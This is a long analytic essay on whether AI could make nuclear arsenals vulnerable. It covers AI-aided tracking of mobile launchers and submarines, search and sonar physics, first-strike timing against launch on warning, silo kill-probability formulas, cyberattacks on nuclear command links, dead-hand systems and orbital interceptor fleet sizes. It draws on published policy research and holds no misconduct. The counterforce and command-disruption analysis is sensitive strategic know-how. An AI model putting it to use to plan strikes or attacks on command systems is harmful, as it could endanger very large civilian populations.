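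A constellation with no gaps would stop launchers from moving unseen between satellite passes, except where it was jammed. Tunnels would still work if they had several exits, or if the trucks leaving them could be either launchers or decoys. China has dug extensive tunnels for its missile forces. Pimpale accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but thinks satellites and AI could locate most launchers that had left their bases.

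### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and scatters light within a short distance, but low-frequency sound travels a long way through it. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener's position. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it works against quiet submarines, but a submarine can hear the pulse from far beyond the sonar's detection range and move away.

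During the Cold War the United States was very good at passive listening. Sound travels most slowly in a certain layer of deep water. Sound waves that leave this layer bend back toward it, so they can carry for hundreds of miles. The US Navy placed a network of underwater microphones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), to take advantage of this. Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The Navy detected them there with SOSUS and sent quiet attack submarines to follow them, sometimes for an entire patrol. Long and Green report at least three collisions in 1970 alone between American submarines and the Soviet submarines they were following.

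Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where each one was, in port or at sea. The Navy also reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, learning about patrol schedules and tactics. This is the best historical support for the argument that a disarming strike could work, because nearly every expert outside government thought at the time that tracking a whole fleet of missile submarines was impossible.

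But it depended on noisy submarines and favorable geography, and both have changed. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. From the 1970s, Soviet submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. Russia and China now keep their missile submarines in defended coastal areas that navies call bastions, where much of the water is too shallow for the deep sound layer to help. Tom Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain its old acoustic advantage.

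Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American sonar might detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km-wide gap between Japanese islands that leads to the Pacific.

| Sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| SOSUS array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine has little reason to go fast. At low speed it might pass within a few kilometers of a towed array unheard.

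Chinese submarines are the easier targets. In 2009, US naval intelligence rated China's missile submarines as noisier than Russian attack submarines of Cold War design. But Chinese sources say the latest versions are quieter, and in 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. China is also part-way through an expansion that *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls arguably the most consequential in undersea military power since the Cold War.

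### How long a search takes

A submarine moving at 5 knots, or about 9 km/h, can travel 222 km in a day. If a tracker loses it for that long, the submarine may be anywhere within about 155,000 square km, an area larger than Greece.

Stefanick gives an example with assumptions that favor the attacker. Five missile submarines patrol an area of 3 million square km, about the size of Russia's or China's bastions. Each stays in its own zone of 600,000 square km, and the attacker knows the boundaries. Ten attack submarines, two to each zone, search at 10 km/h, and nobody tries to stop them. Their sonar detects everything within 10 km and never gives a false alarm.

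Each hunter sweeps a strip 20 km wide, so it covers 200 square km an hour. Two of them take about 63 days to cover a zone, and if the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five. But a moving submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it by time *t* is then roughly

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is the 63 days that one full sweep takes. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times as long, or some 180 days, and even then the chance of having found all five is only 77 percent. A search of months could matter in a long conventional war, but it is no use for a strike that has to catch every submarine at once.

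The defender will also be searching for the hunter. If the defender's seabed sensors are three times as likely as the hunter to make the first detection in any given hour, the defender finds the hunter first 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected pursuer past those sensors. An attacker that starts trailing the submarine as it leaves port avoids having to search for it, but the defender can concentrate its sensors near the port.

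### What AI adds at sea

Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a best case for finding submarines with AI. AI would combine data from thousands of sonars, magnetic sensors and satellites, direct underwater drones toward faint signals, and perhaps break into the networks a navy uses to communicate with its submarines. Hacking may be the most promising of these, because a hacker who can read the patrol orders doesn't have to search the ocean. During the Cold War, cable taps gave the United States information that better microphones couldn't.

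The gains in listening for submarines look smaller. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that the only real improvement in detection came from using AI to process passive sonar. Sanchez describes this improvement as evolutionary.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI let a listener detect a sound four times weaker than before. If sound weakens with the square of distance, the detection range would double. In Stefanick's example, each hunter would then sweep a strip twice as wide, and the search would take 90 days instead of 180. But background noise varies by more than a factor of four. In the deep South China Sea it can change by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and in the Barents Sea it has recently been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping increases.

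False alarms also limit tracking. A detector sensitive enough to catch very faint signals will raise false alarms over millions of square kilometers, and tracking software has to decide which alarms belong to the same object. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become dense enough, trackers can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power. Better AI could push this limit back by discarding more of the false alarms before they reach the tracker, but how far depends on whether the submarine's signal is in the data at all.

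Asia Times reports a more dramatic claim from Chinese articles, that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the defense institute RUSI point out that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors, both active and passive, and probably a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines. An attacker could hardly install such a network in a rival's home waters without a fight. The claim is more believable for China's own coastal waters, where the system would protect Chinese submarines by finding the American ones that came to hunt them.

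### Wakes, lasers, magnets and drones

Satellites can easily find a submarine in port or on the surface. Once it dives, they have to detect its effects on the water above. A submarine leaves a turbulent wake and sets off waves inside the ocean, and these can slightly change the pattern of ripples that radar detects on the surface. American and Soviet scientists have studied this since the 1970s. The effect is real, but it weakens sharply if the submarine is slow or deep, as missile submarines on patrol are. It also weakens sharply in strong wind, or if the radar's distance is large relative to its speed, as it is in orbit. Stefanick found no evidence that a single radar satellite could detect missile submarines on patrol reliably without a very large number of false alarms.

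*Lasers* can penetrate seawater, but not far. If each meter of clear seawater removes 4 percent of the light, a pulse that travels 100 meters down and back returns with 0.03 percent of its strength. From 200 meters, less than a ten-millionth comes back, before counting losses at the surface and in the air. Clouds also block lasers, and they cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. To hit a 10-meter-wide object three times as it passed overhead, a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second, which Stefanick estimates would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts. Such a laser is feasible, and AI-driven engineering might make it cheap, but depth and clouds would still limit what it could detect.

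A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect the disturbance from about 1 km away. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could extend this range to 6 km, but because the signal fades with the cube of distance, the sensors would have to detect a signal about 216 times weaker. At that sensitivity, cheap magnetic decoys would work very well. A satellite 500 km up would still be far out of range, so the sensor has to be on an aircraft or underwater vehicle that is already close to the submarine.

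The remaining option is for *underwater drones* to follow each submarine. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of them to do this. One Chinese analysis of a large drone with an improved power source gave it a range of 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which is about 12 days of travel. Missile submarines patrol for months, so drones would have to relieve one another wherever the submarine happened to be.

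Stefanick assumes that drones can signal one another over 10 km. Spacing them 10 km apart across 10 million square km of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Stefanick calls this impractical, but that objection would be weaker if AI cut manufacturing costs, since Pimpale proposes putting as many interceptors in orbit. Lower costs would help less with the communication problem, because a signal loud enough to carry 10 km would probably reach the submarine too. If the drones used quieter signals with a range of 5 km, the attacker would need four times as many drones.

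Experts disagree about whether these limits will hold. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, that hiding missile submarines from future sensors may prove impossible. Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because sensors and drones are easier to use in a country's own defended waters than in another country's. Stefanick's reasoning seems stronger for the near term, since it rests on known physics and on where each side has to operate. It is weaker as a forecast about AI that finds new physical effects to measure, because nobody can yet calculate the limits of sensors that would use them.

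### Can AI hide as well as it can find?

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report on RAND's 2017 workshops, argues that AI can help deception as much as detection. A system that finds launchers has learned which features distinguish them from other trucks. A defender with its own AI can estimate those features, remove them from real launchers and add them to fakes. The defender can also send out false radio traffic or stage fake patrols so that the attacker's system learns the wrong patterns, which means that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help the attacker.

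*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) also finds that the technologies that could expose mobile forces offer new ways to deceive an enemy. At sea, for example, a defender can record one of its own submarines and play the sound through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia has designed a drone, the Surrogat-V, to imitate a submarine over a range of about 1,400 km. High frequencies would expose a fake, but in shallow water they fade with distance, so a hunter has to come closer to check and may give itself away.

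Pimpale replies that the leader in AI can answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent the next. On this view, if a new decoy fools the satellites, better AI will tell it from a real target, and the rival will have to invent another. An article in War on the Rocks adds that AI can improve the vehicles that carry sensors, so skeptics shouldn't judge it only as software for sorting images.

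Developing AI faster helps an attacker overcome decoys only if it finds out that they have fooled it. When a known decoy appears in an exercise, a faster developer can train its system against it within days. If the decoy works perfectly, or stays in a warehouse until war breaks out, the attacker has nothing to train on. Shanahan warns that errors can spread through connected AI systems and that people under stress tend to trust machines too much, so a system might wrongly list every launcher as found and its operators might believe it.

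Rapid progress in software also does little to help find missiles hidden in tunnels or submarines masked by ocean noise. It would help more against Russia, which Pimpale expects to rely on open models several years behind the best, than against China, which could use nearly equal AI to design its decoys.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

While a rival's launchers are still in their garrisons, satellites would mainly have to detect departures. This is much easier than searching a whole country, because the attacker can concentrate on a few dozen gates and roads. The attacker would still need to know which sheds were empty and where any launchers on exercise had gone, but existing kinds of radar, cameras and signals intelligence could plausibly account for nearly all the launchers.

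Submarines at sea are therefore the main obstacle, since the attacker needs to know where each one is when it attacks. If three were at sea and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of trailing each one, it would be trailing all three 73 percent of the time. The United States could conceivably do this against China, which has six submarines that are still fairly noisy, but it would need luck and years of practice near Chinese ports. Russia would be harder, because its newer submarines are quieter and it can search for trailing submarines as its own leave port.

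A Chinese attacker seems to have no hope of finding every American ballistic missile submarine with any known sensor. The United States typically keeps more than half of its 14 at sea. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they have tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean to hide in.

### An alerted rival

A rival that has dispersed its launchers and submarines can also start jamming, deploy decoys and change routes. The attacker then has to search for dozens or hundreds of launchers at once while the rival's forces interfere with its aircraft and drones. The attacker also has only hours or days to do the work at sea that took months in Stefanick's generous example.

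AI and a large radar constellation might still find most of the launchers on open roads, but they would be very unlikely to find all of them, and even less likely to find every submarine. Suppose an American attack on an alerted China found and destroyed 90 percent of its 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and five of its six submarines. About 13 launchers would survive, along with one submarine carrying 12 missiles. Even if defenses had a 95 percent chance of stopping each of those 25 missiles, there would be about a 72 percent chance that at least one got through.

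## Could a first strike land before the other side launches?

Unlike submarines, silos are in locations the attacker knows, but the missiles in them can launch within minutes of a warning. To destroy them on the ground, the attacker's warheads have to land before the rival can detect the attack, decide what to do and fire.

### Flight time against decision time

Pimpale breaks launch on warning into six steps. Sensors detect the attack, the data reach the country's leaders, and the leaders work out who is attacking and how. Then an order goes out, the crews carry out the launch, and the missiles fly far enough from their silos to be safe. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so a delay anywhere delays the launch.

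Suppose the alarm reaches a command center four minutes after the attacker fires, which is roughly the time the Pentagon reports for China's warning satellites. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. If sending the order, launching and flying clear took another five minutes, the rival's missiles would be safe after 24 minutes. The comparison of the attacker's options below uses Pimpale's flight times for the two ballistic missiles and rough calculations for the other weapons.

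| Weapon | Time from firing to impact | What the rival can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | About 30 minutes between the United States and Russia or China | Satellites see the launch, and radars confirm it about 15 minutes before impact |
| Submarine missile fired close to the coast on a low trajectory | About 10 minutes to a target 3,000 km inland, under 5 near the coast | Satellites see the launch, but radars have little time to confirm it |
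| Subsonic cruise missile | Over an hour for 1,000 km | Satellites don't see it, and radars may miss it because it flies low |
| Nuclear weapon in a 500 km orbit | Roughly 4 to 9 minutes | There is no launch to see, though radars may pick up the falling warhead |

In this example a land-based missile arrives six minutes too late, while a submarine missile arrives 14 minutes early. But an American submarine firing one missile a minute would need about 20 minutes to fire 20, and the last would land half an hour after the rival detected the first. The attacker could fire faster, or fire only a few missiles from each submarine. The second option requires more submarines near the rival's coast, where the rival is more likely to notice one. A low trajectory also keeps the warhead in the atmosphere for longer, which usually makes it less accurate.

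Land-based missiles take 20 minutes longer to arrive than submarine missiles, so using both creates another difficulty for the attacker. If it fires them all at once, the rival has 20 minutes to launch from any silo that survives the submarine missiles. If it times them to land together, it has to fire the land-based missiles first, which gives the rival the full half hour of warning.

A rival might not launch its missiles on warning of an attack. A 1981 Reagan administration directive said the United States would not rely on doing so, but should leave Soviet planners unsure. In 1997 a National Security Council official said the policy was to confirm actual detonations before retaliating. Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use if there is reliable information that a massive air and space attack is crossing its border, and a Chinese military document accepts launching before enemy warheads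 land. Pimpale suspects that all three countries would probably wait for at least one explosion. That may be right, but an attacker that relied on it could lose its own cities if it misjudged how a few frightened people would behave.

### Weapons based in orbit

A bomb released in orbit keeps moving sideways at 7.6 km per second, so it needs a rocket to push it out of orbit. From 500 km up, a downward push of 1 km per second would bring it to the ground in about 9 minutes, some 4,000 km farther along its path. A push of 2 km per second would cut that to between 4 and 5 minutes but take far more fuel. An orbital weapon is therefore not much faster than a missile from a nearby submarine. Its advantage is that a small rocket firing in orbit is much less conspicuous than the bright plume of a missile launch, which warning satellites are built to detect.

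Each orbital weapon is out of reach of its target most of the time. But an attacker chooses when to strike, so it could group its weapons to pass over the rival's silos together. It would then have only about two chances a day to strike.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It doesn't ban conventional weapons there, or nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. Pimpale therefore considers orbital nuclear bombs an option only for a secret program, and imagines one that hides its warheads inside a supposed data center in space. The disguise would have to hold while the state built and launched hundreds of warheads.

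Fractional orbital bombardment is legally ambiguous. The weapon enters an orbit-like path but comes down before completing a full circuit, and Pimpale reports that most observers think the treaty permits it. It can approach from a direction that the rival's radars don't face. China tested such a system in 2021. The Soviet Union developed one during the Cold War but gave it up, partly because it was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller payload.

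A conventional orbital weapon would be legal but weak. A one-tonne projectile that hit the ground at 3 km per second would release about as much energy as one ton of TNT, so it would have to strike the silo itself.

### Can a warhead that arrives in time destroy a silo?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that silos no longer protect missiles. Lieber and Press (2017) took formulas that nuclear analysts have used for decades and applied them to American missiles of 1985 and 2017. The target was a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys it is

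$$P = R\left(1 - 0.5^{(L/C)^2}\right)$$

where *R* is the chance that the missile works, *L* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *C* is the radius within which half of the warheads land.

For the Minuteman III, America's land-based missile, better guidance reportedly cut *C* from 183 to 120 meters. If the missile works 80 percent of the time and *L* is about 233 meters, the formula gives 54 percent for 1985 and 74 percent for 2017, which matches the article's results. Submarine missiles improved much more, from 9 percent to 80 percent with the larger of their two warheads. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief also by Lieber and Press, puts the submarine figure at about 90 percent, probably because it assumes higher reliability. Modern warheads almost never miss by enough to matter, so the chance of a kill is close to the chance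 that the missile works, and Lieber and Press think 90 percent is more realistic than the traditional 80.

An attacker can guard against missile failure by sending more than one warhead to each silo, but for decades "fratricide" between warheads limited this. The first explosion can destroy a warhead that follows within 3 to 5 seconds. After 6 to 8 seconds, its debris forms a dust cloud that can wreck incoming warheads for about 20 minutes. That left time for two warheads per silo, but hardly for a third. Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has largely solved the problem, because a warhead that explodes near the silo now nearly always destroys it, and a missile that breaks down on the way makes no dust cloud over the target to stop the next warhead.

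In one model, an attack on 200 silos with two 1985 land-based warheads per silo leaves 42 intact. With three modern submarine warheads per silo and 90 percent reliability, the expected number of surviving silos rounds to zero. A newer fuse adjusts the height of the explosion to compensate when a warhead is flying long or short. With this fuse, even the smaller submarine warhead destroys all but one of the 200 silos when two are fired at each.

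Even if the expected number of surviving silos rounds to zero, one could still survive. If each warhead fails one time in ten, all three aimed at a silo will fail one time in a thousand. Across 200 silos, that leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. The attack would also use up a large part of the American arsenal. China has 343 silos for intercontinental missiles. Many may be empty, but an attacker that couldn't tell which would have to hit them all. At three warheads per silo, that would take 1,029 of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed.

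A first strike on Russia would take more warheads. Pimpale describes a 2006 study in which Lieber and Press modeled an American surprise attack on Russia at a low level of alert. The modeled attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 aimpoints, which is about 1,100 more warheads than the United States now deploys. Greater accuracy would reduce the number needed. The United States could also load stored warheads onto missiles, but Russia might notice.

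Lieber and Press present their results as a measure of trends. They acknowledge that their tables leave out launch on warning, the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the skill of its forces. Their model is therefore strong evidence that a well-aimed attack would destroy a silo, but not that it would do so before the missile was launched.

Critics have mostly challenged the other half of the article, which argues that better sensors are exposing submarines and mobile launchers. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the trend but notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about Soviet submarines. Ludvik also notes that they admit in a footnote that results for North Korea's roads don't carry over directly to countries as big as Russia and China. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, opens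 with the objection that the two had no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines. Neither criticism gives much reason to think that silos would survive a first strike.

### The fastest strike is not the least deadly

Lieber and Press also argue that a strike on nuclear forces need no longer kill millions. Most fallout comes from explosions near the ground, which suck up debris and make it radioactive. A bomb that explodes high enough avoids this, but it has to be small, because a large bomb would then be too high to crush the silo. For a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, the largest weapon that can destroy it without much fallout is 0.35 kilotons. For a mobile launcher's shelter, which can withstand a third of that pressure, the limit is 50 kilotons.

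Lieber and Press used Defense Department software that models fallout to compare two nuclear attacks on five imaginary hardened sites around the edges of North Korea. One attack used ten 455-kiloton warheads, two per site, and the other used twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs, four per site. Both attacks had a better than 95 percent chance of destroying any given site. In the simulation, the large warheads killed millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. The small bombs killed about as many people as conventional military operations would, as long as the sites were outside cities. Lieber and Press give no exact counts, and they warn that the wind would change the details of the result for the large warheads.

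This would be difficult to scale up to China's silos. Using four bombs on each of 343 silos would take 1,372 bombs, or 21 for every nuclear-capable US bomber. The bombs would also take hours to arrive, because aircraft have to carry them to their targets. A 5-kiloton missile warhead, which Lieber and Press also consider, would arrive much sooner, but it is well above the 0.35-kiloton limit, so it could destroy a silo of this strength only by exploding low enough to cause fallout. An attacker that wanted both speed and few deaths would need a missile warhead of about 0.3 kilotons that lands within 10 to 15 meters of its target. AI might help engineers design one, but Lieber and Press attribute that accuracy only to a guided bomb.

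Conventional weapons would avoid the fallout entirely. Ludvik thinks they may become the greater threat to nuclear arsenals in the long run, because leaders who considered striking arsenals in the past strongly preferred conventional weapons. Lieber and Press had already argued in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that conventional weapons leave too little margin for error. The most powerful American conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. The conventional bomb must therefore hit a hardened target directly, and jamming or even bad weather can push it off course.

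### How a nuclear order travels

An AI lead does little to shorten flight times, which depend on distance and speed. It could help more by delaying the rival's launch. In the 24-minute example above, a delay of just over six minutes would let land-based missiles hit the rival's silos before launch, and the attacker wouldn't need to bring submarines close to the coast.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the American chain of command. Only the president can order a nuclear launch. Warning data and communications come together at a command center in the Pentagon, with backups that include the Raven Rock bunker in Pennsylvania. A launch order goes out as a short encrypted message, and crews check its codes before acting. It travels by several routes at once, including satellites, radio links to aircraft, and very low frequency radio, which can reach submarines a short way below the surface.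 If the ground centers are destroyed, crews on E-6B aircraft can send the order to submarines through a long trailing antenna and launch the silo missiles themselves.

Communication links to silos are the hardest to cut, because a state can bury many cables cheaply. Pimpale reasons that beyond a certain number of cables, attacking the silos themselves would be easier. Submarines have fewer links, but delay helps an attacker much less against them because they don't need to fire quickly. Pimpale also notes that in 1991 the United States stopped keeping the aircraft that relay messages to its submarines constantly airborne, so a surprise attack might catch them on the ground.

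The attacker could also try to kill the other side's leaders, which Pimpale guesses would delay retaliation by about 10 minutes while authority passed to someone else. But a nuclear explosion in a capital would kill a great many civilians and remove the people who could surrender.

### Where a cyberattack might cause delay

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. It might disable early warning or disrupt outgoing orders, which would mainly buy time for the rest of the attack. Even a partial intrusion could make leaders doubt what their screens showed during the few minutes they have to respond. Shanahan adds that an adversary could use AI to fabricate statements by senior leaders or to manipulate the signs that analysts watch for.

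Much of the American system uses old analog technology that modern malware can't easily attack. The United States is now replacing it with digital equipment, and Hays warns that this creates new weak points, especially where old and new systems connect. Isolating a network from the internet helps but isn't a complete defense, because the Stuxnet malware reached isolated computers.

The defender's main protection is having many separate systems. The American network has more than 150, and Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to run their systems on different software and frequencies and to defend them with AI. An attacker that breaks into one system may gain nothing if the warning or the order gets through on another. If an order goes out by five independent routes and a cyberattack has an 80 percent chance of blocking each, it has only a 33 percent chance of blocking all five. The attacker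 would do much better if the routes shared a flaw, such as a bug in software they all use, and AI could greatly speed up the search for such flaws.

Software can't do much about a deep bunker either. Some command posts lie about 700 meters underground, and Nikita Lalwani said they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Pimpale thinks a more powerful penetrating bomb could reach most such bunkers, but existing designs are so heavy that only bombers can carry them.

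### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Testing malware on the real command network could look like the start of a war, so an attacker has to practice on a model of it. Winter-Levy pointed out that the model will be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world. Better AI could build a more faithful model from the same intelligence, but it couldn't include a backup radio that no spy had reported.

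The attacker also has to keep its access to the network until the day of the attack. Before then, the rival may discover that access or replace the compromised computer. The rival could also unknowingly close the security hole with a routine software update, and the attacker might not find out until the attack failed.

The United States tests the Minuteman III by firing it from California across the Pacific, so its accuracy on the Arctic route to Russia is untested. If some error on that route pushes every warhead off course in the same direction, a second or third warhead fired at the same target will miss too. Analysts call this error bias, and Leitenberg (2026), a history of American counterforce weapons, lists it among the main constraints on those weapons. Satellite mapping of the Earth's gravity has probably made the bias small, but Lieber and Press use a formula that sets it to zero.

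### Retaliation without leaders

Some states have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, the crew opens the letter, which may tell them to fire. Cutting the submarine's communications wouldn't stop the crew from firing, and might help convince them that the attack had happened.

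The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which is reportedly still active in Russia. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone. According to Pimpale, Perimeter instead passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, who then decide whether to launch. Pimpale's version seems more likely because it draws on testimony from a retired Soviet general, who said the government briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of an accidental war too great.

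American presidents have delegated some launch authority to military commanders in the past, though the details are secret. Today, if the ground command centers stop working, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures.

Goldstein and Salib expect more of this if AI seems about to make arsenals vulnerable. A state could spread launch authority among more people, or build a dead hand that fires unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. They also suggest that a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote part of its own territory. They argue that enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter that harmed everyone. Interceptors could not prevent this because the weapons would not be launched.

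The threat is weaker than it sounds. Nuclear winter depends mainly on soot from burning cities, and bombs that explode in a desert or underground would produce far less of it. Fallout would still spread, but most of it would land on the state that made the threat and its neighbors. The attacker could also look for the stockpile beforehand. Even so, a desperate government might find the threat useful, since an attacker would have to be sure it was a bluff before striking.

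All these arrangements raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch, which is why Goldstein and Salib call them extraordinarily dangerous. If a dead hand is set to launch when a regular message stops arriving, a power failure, a lost code or a cyberattack meant only to cause delay could start a war. Launch on warning has a record of false alarms. In 1980 a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that hundreds of missiles were on their way. About a minute before he planned to telephone the president, he learned in a second call that the report was a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for a missile launch.

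In both cases people had time to doubt the machine, and a dead hand would take that time away. If all nine nuclear states built one, and each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of firing by mistake, there would be a 24 percent chance of at least one accidental launch within 30 years.

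## Could interceptors in orbit stop the missiles that survive?

If an attack on an alerted China left 13 mobile launchers and one submarine, the defenses would face about 25 missiles. A missile is easiest to see in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines burn. It is then a single large target with a bright exhaust, and it still carries all its warheads and decoys. After the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase, and then fall through the atmosphere in under a minute.

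An interceptor has to be close by to reach a missile in its boost phase. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found that interceptors on ships or drones just off the coast could catch some slow-burning North Korean missiles, but often couldn't reach fast-burning ones. China's new silos lie deep inland, so only interceptors in orbit could pass overhead.

A space-based interceptor would be a satellite carrying a small rocket. The satellite, which engineers call a lifejacket, supplies power and communications and stays behind when the rocket fires. The rocket's last stage, the kill vehicle, then steers itself into the missile. The required constellation of these satellites doesn't exist yet, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*.

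### How many must be in orbit for one to be in reach

Most orbiting interceptors are out of reach of a given launch site at any moment, so the size of the fleet depends on the absentee ratio, the number that must be in orbit for one to be in reach. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) calculates this ratio with a model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 to argue for Brilliant Pebbles.

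An interceptor with speed *v* can fly a distance *v*(*t<sub>b</sub>* − *t<sub>r</sub>*) before a missile's engines stop. The burn time, *t<sub>b</sub>*, is how long the engines run. The release time, *t<sub>r</sub>*, is the delay between the missile's launch and the firing of an interceptor at it. During that delay, sensors must detect the missile, computers must work out where it is going, and a person or a program must decide to shoot. An interceptor can help stop missiles from a field of radius *r* if it starts within *v*(*t<sub>b</sub>* − *t<sub>r</sub>*) + *r* of the field's center.

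The satellites spend all their time over a band of the Earth between latitude *L* north and latitude *L* south. That band has an area of 4π*R*² sin *L*, where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,378 km. Dividing it by the area of the circle within reach gives the absentee ratio. Multiplying by *n*, the number of missiles launched together, gives the size of the fleet:

$$N = n \times \frac{4R^2 \sin L}{\left(v(t_b - t_r) + r\right)^2}$$

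China's densest silo field, near Hami in western China, has 110 silos within 25 km of its center and reaches 42.45°N. The Pentagon expects the new northern silos to hold solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class, which may burn for around 190 seconds. An interceptor released 30 seconds after launch and flying at 4 km per second can cover 640 km before the missile burns out, so it has to start within 665 km of the field's center. Keeping one interceptor in range requires 248 in orbit (the absentee ratio), so stopping all 110 missiles takes about 27,300 interceptors.

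Lair and colleagues estimate that building and launching that fleet would cost $118 billion. Air resistance brings satellites down from such low orbits in about five years, so keeping the fleet up would cost another $24 billion a year. For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, had about 10,500 satellites in September 2026.

That fleet gets one shot at each missile, and two shots each would require about 54,600 interceptors. In the model, interceptors also reach full speed instantly. At the average acceleration of 10 g that the American Physical Society panel assumed, an interceptor takes about 41 seconds to reach 4 km per second. This shortens its reach by about 80 km and raises the number needed for one shot per missile from 27,300 to about 35,000.

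Another 120 silos lie at Yumen, roughly 380 km from Hami. The circles around the two fields overlap, so many of the same interceptors would have to deal with both. If all 230 missiles launched at once, stopping them would take about 42,000 interceptors by the same method, assuming instant acceleration.

Satellites bunch together near the northern and southern limits of their orbits, so a defender can concentrate its fleet at the missiles' latitude by choosing orbits that barely reach it. The panel thought this might cut the number of satellites needed by as much as half. It also thought much of that reduction could disappear in practice, because missiles aimed at different American cities pass through different latitudes and the defender can't know in advance where it will have to intercept them.

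### Why faster interceptors save so little

Doubling an interceptor's speed roughly doubles its reach, so the fleet can shrink to about a quarter of its size. But a rocket has to carry fuel to accelerate its own fuel, and its mass therefore grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. Using equations by the physicist David Wright, Lair and colleagues calculated that the booster would weigh 415 kg for a speed of 4 km per second, 1,215 kg for 6 and 3,775 kg for 8. Each extra 2 km per second triples it. For Hami, with a release time of 30 seconds, the fleets compare as follows:

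| Interceptor speed | Satellites | Mass of each | Total mass in orbit | Cost of first fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 27,319 | 715 kg | 19,500 tonnes | $118 billion |
| 6 km/s | 12,452 | 1,835 kg | 22,800 tonnes | $112 billion |
| 8 km/s | 7,094 | 5,420 kg | 38,400 tonnes | $171 billion |

The middle fleet looks cheapest partly because Lair and colleagues assumed every interceptor costs $1.3 million, excluding launch, regardless of its size. Larger interceptors would probably cost more.

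Trimble reported in *Booz Allen Proposes Brilliant Swarm Space-Based Interceptor System* that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had offered a fleet of 2,000 much lighter interceptors, weighing 40 to 80 kg each, for $25 billion. According to defensehub's summary in *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, Wright objects that the kill vehicle alone needs to weigh about 95 kg with its fuel, because it has to change its velocity by up to 2.5 km per second in the final approach. Even if the 2,000 satellites were spread evenly, each would have to weigh about 2,490 kg to reach missiles in their boost phase. Satellites of 240 kg would leave more than three quarters of the sky at middle latitudes undefended, and a rival could predict where the gaps would be.

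Pimpale's proposed interceptors weigh 1,000 kg each, so they don't have this problem. AI could also help engineers lighten the kill vehicle. The booster and lifejacket scale with it, so halving its mass would roughly halve the whole satellite's mass. But even with better engineering, the fuel needed would still grow exponentially with speed, and a satellite in low orbit still couldn't stay over one place, because it moves at 7.6 km per second.

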